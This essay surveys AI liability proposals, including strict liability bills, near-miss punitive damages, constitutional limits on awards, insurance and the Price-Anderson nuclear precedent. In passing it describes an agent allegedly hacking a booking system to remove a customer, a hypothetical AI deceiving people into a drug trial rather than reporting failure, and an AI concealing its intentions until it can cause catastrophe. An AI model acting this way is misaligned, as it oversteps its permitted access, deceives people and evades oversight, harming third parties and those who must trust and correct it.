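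The institute also complains that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to their customers. Suppose a startup builds a hospital assistant on a developer's model and agrees to reimburse the developer for any claims. If a flaw in the model shuts down 40 hospitals, the patients can still sue the developer, because they never signed the contract. But the developer can then demand reimbursement from the startup, which had little ability to test or fix the model. The model legislation would make such clauses unenforceable for catastrophic harm.

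These contracts seem unfair, but the bill does not show how common they are. They may matter least in a catastrophe, because a startup worth $20 million cannot reimburse a developer for a loss of $1 billion. They weaken a developer's incentives more when the harm is a few million dollars. A companion bill on product liability, summarized by Future of Life Institute (2026), would cancel similar clauses. It would treat the developer as the model's manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

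Some of these contracts are reasonable. A bank that uses a model for mortgages despite the developer's warning could fairly agree to pay for the results. A narrower rule would cancel only clauses that make customers pay for flaws they could not have found or fixed.

### Liability bills in Congress and the states

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a rule that Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. Unlike the model bill, the rule does not seem to require a catastrophe. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The rule would protect people like that customer and companies in Hugging Face's position.

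The rule's reach would depend on whose intentions count. If a user tells a model to attack a clinic, the user intends the attack even though the developer does not. Developers would face far more liability if the rule covered such misuse than if it covered only agents that acted against their users' instructions. The bill's sponsors also plan civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Such penalties normally go to the government, so victims would need the liability rule to recover anything.

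Other lawmakers have narrower proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

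A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed a middle course. A developer would have to compensate non-users harmed by its model if the model's conduct would be negligent or intentional wrongdoing in a human, and the developer's own care would not necessarily excuse it. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) objects to relying mainly on tort law to regulate AI so early, because judges and state officials often lack the expertise and states may set conflicting rules. Strict liability reduces the first problem, since judges would no longer have to decide what careful AI development looks like, but it doesn't prevent conflicts between state laws.

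### Open models and market concentration

*Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) raises three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

The objection about open models is serious. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up control of the model and may earn no money from the release to pay for insurance. The model bill would make the developer strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or a version derived from it, so some developers would stop publishing parameters.

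Supporters can reply that this is the purpose of the rule. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because it is free. The bill would not affect the many open models that are too weak to cause a catastrophe. But Weil acknowledges that courts may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the harm occurs. Strict liability might therefore discourage American companies from publishing models while equally dangerous Chinese ones remain available.

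The reasoning behind the last objection is probably that a developer who must pay for disasters involving another company's hospital assistant may prefer to build the assistant itself. It would then control how hospitals used the model and keep all the revenue. Large developers could also afford the liability more easily than small ones. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes would weaken this incentive, because the rule would not cover most ordinary failures. Letting developers recover a share of the damages from careless deployers would also help, but the model bill allows them to seek contributions only from other frontier developers. This restriction protects small companies from ruinous claims but gives developers a reason to stop supplying them.

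### Harm larger than a company's assets

The best reason to doubt that strict liability would work is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion loss. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected cost is only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger completely, even though the safeguard is worth five times that.

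Once a possible loss exceeds a company's assets, a loss ten times larger would cost the company no more. And if a catastrophe is bad enough, there may be no courts left to hear the case.

This problem affects negligence as well as strict liability, but it is particularly awkward for the model bill because the bill applies only to very large harms. A rich developer could pay for $1 billion of property damage but not for a million deaths.

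### Damages for a near miss

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim needs as compensation. These would reflect the catastrophic risk the company had taken.

He imagines an AI that runs a drug trial and cannot find enough volunteers. Instead of reporting the problem, it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries. But an AI that is willing to deceive people to finish a task might do something far worse if it had more power, and compensating the victims does not cover that danger.

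Suppose the model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion loss also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a warning event, a smaller harm of the same kind that the company can afford to pay for. To make the company face the full expected loss of $5 billion, a court would have to charge it $50 billion after the warning event, because a 10% chance of paying $50 billion costs $5 billion on average. If the warning event did $50 million of harm, the award would be 1,000 times that amount.

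The rarer the warning events, the larger each award has to be.

| Chance of a warning event | Warning events for each catastrophe | Award needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | $50 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | $500 billion |

No AI developer could easily pay the last of these. Weil accepts that his proposal fails if warning events are too rare, and says that regulators might then need to approve AI systems in advance, much as they do new drugs. An AI that hid its intentions until it could do great damage would give no warning.

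The size of the award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award in the middle row is either $50 billion or $500 million. Weil calls for research into better methods, but juries would use the current ones for some time.

Huge awards would also give companies more reason to hide near misses. A developer that discovers its agent inside a stranger's network and reports the break-in might owe a few million dollars under current law, but $50 billion under Weil's rule. The proposal therefore needs heavy penalties for concealment and some way for outsiders to detect concealment.

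### What the Constitution allows

American courts would probably strike down a punitive award of 1,000 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a jury ordered an insurance company to pay $145 million in punitive damages for mistreating a customer whose compensation was $1 million. The US Supreme Court held that the award violated the company's right to due process. It set no strict maximum, but said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

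An award of nine times $50 million would be $450 million. With a 1-in-10 chance of paying it, the company would face an expected cost of $45 million, less than 1% of the expected harm it had created.

Weil's supporters can point to *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld punitive damages more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court explained that this comparison counts only potential harm to the person suing. Nearly all the people an AI catastrophe would kill are not parties to the lawsuit over the drug trial. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, and a careful developer has shown neither.

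A legislature could change the recklessness requirement for punitive damages, but not the constitutional limit on them. It might instead create a civil penalty, payable to the state, for taking catastrophic risks. That would avoid the limits on punitive damages, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. If officials had to estimate the risk and set the penalty, the scheme would look much more like regulation.

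### When insurance improves safety

Insurance lets a company pay for losses larger than its assets. It might also make the company safer, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

Insured companies may become less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect their customers, refuse to cover the most reckless, and make each customer pay the first part of any loss. They can also charge riskier customers more. If an insurer charges $50 million a year for a developer with a good monitor and $80 million for one without, a developer can save $30 million a year in premiums by buying a $10 million monitor. If the insurer charges both $65 million, the premium gives developers no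 reason to buy one.

Insurers have often failed to improve safety. Trout notes that some have charged too little to win customers, and others have encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information. He sees less potential for insurance to make products safer, because customers already punish companies whose products hurt them. He thinks it can help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, where market pressure is weak and people tend to be overconfident about rare disasters.

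For frontier AI, Trout recommends requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized insurer. He would not let a developer use an insurer it wholly owns, since it would then be insuring itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could profit from such a requirement, though the company did not fund the study.

LawAI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) points out that companies have no reason to insure against harming others if they do not expect courts to hold them liable. Making insurance compulsory does not solve this, because insurers would base premiums on what they expected to pay, not on the harm the public suffered. A liability shield for developers would therefore weaken their insurers' incentives as well.

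Weil's proposal is also harder to combine with insurance in some states. California and New York, for example, do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so a developer would have to pay a $50 billion award from its own assets.

### A mutual insurer

A mutual insurer belongs to the companies it insures. Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) propose one for frontier AI in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool safety research. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts finding out what went wrong.

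Because each member would help to pay for the others' accidents, OpenAI would have a financial reason to ask why if Anthropic left a monitor off. The members also understand frontier models better than any ordinary insurer. Weil admits that developers do too little safety research even when they are liable for their own accidents, because a developer that pays for a safety discovery gets only part of the benefit. Shared research would address this gap.

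But the mutual would have perhaps half a dozen competing members. They might keep secrets from it, or quietly agree to be lenient with each other, as the Nasdaq dealers did when they policed themselves. One catastrophe could also bankrupt the mutual and several members together. A mutual could make accidents of a few billion dollars less likely and ensure that victims were paid, but like the companies that owned it, it would not have enough money to cover anything much larger.

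### Nuclear liability as a precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 applied a similar idea to nuclear power. American operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions total about $16 billion, and the act protects the industry from liability beyond that. After a serious enough accident, an operator can't avoid liability by arguing that it was careful.

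The scheme gives victims a large fund and every operator a stake in the safety of the others' plants. But if an accident caused $500 billion in damage, the industry would pay only about 3% of it. Weil therefore thinks a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. He adds that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, while nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe.

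The regulator that closed Peach Bottom also oversees these plants, so the nuclear precedent supports combining liability with regulation, which can address risks that no operator could pay for. It does not support capping AI developers' liability without also regulating them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a no-fault fund that would compensate people harmed by AI agents, as an alternative to liability. The fund would help victims quickly, but it would do little to make developers safer unless the riskier ones paid more into it.

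### Is it enough to pay?

A developer that pays for all the harm it causes might seem to have bought the right to take the risk, much as a driver pays to use a toll road, and so to have no further duty.

A party can owe compensation without having acted wrongly. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a captain kept his steamship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court thought he had acted sensibly but still made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage. Likewise, a developer that releases a useful model with every reasonable precaution may owe compensation if the model wrecks someone's servers.

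Paying for the harm an act causes does not by itself make the act permissible. If the captain had expected the ship to crush a man standing on the dock, he could not have justified staying by planning to compensate the man's widow. Money can replace a server, and many owners would accept the risk at the right price, but it cannot compensate the dead, and most of the people whom AI endangers have never agreed to any price. Developers therefore still have a duty not to impose such risks without a good justification, even if the law makes them pay for the results.

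Putting a price on a harm can also make people take the duty to avoid it less seriously. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports on ten Israeli day-care centers, some of which began to fine parents who picked up their children late. The number of late parents at those centers roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. The parents had apparently started to see lateness as a service they could buy. The fines were only a few dollars, far less than a liability that could bankrupt an AI company, but a developer with good insurance might also come to see break-ins as a business expense.

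The price may also be wrong, because the insurer or court that sets it usually knows less than the developer. If a developer's own tests suggest that a disaster is ten times as likely as its insurer believes, its premium is about a tenth of what it should be. The developer ought to tell the insurer and reduce the danger, even if nobody would ever find out that it knew.
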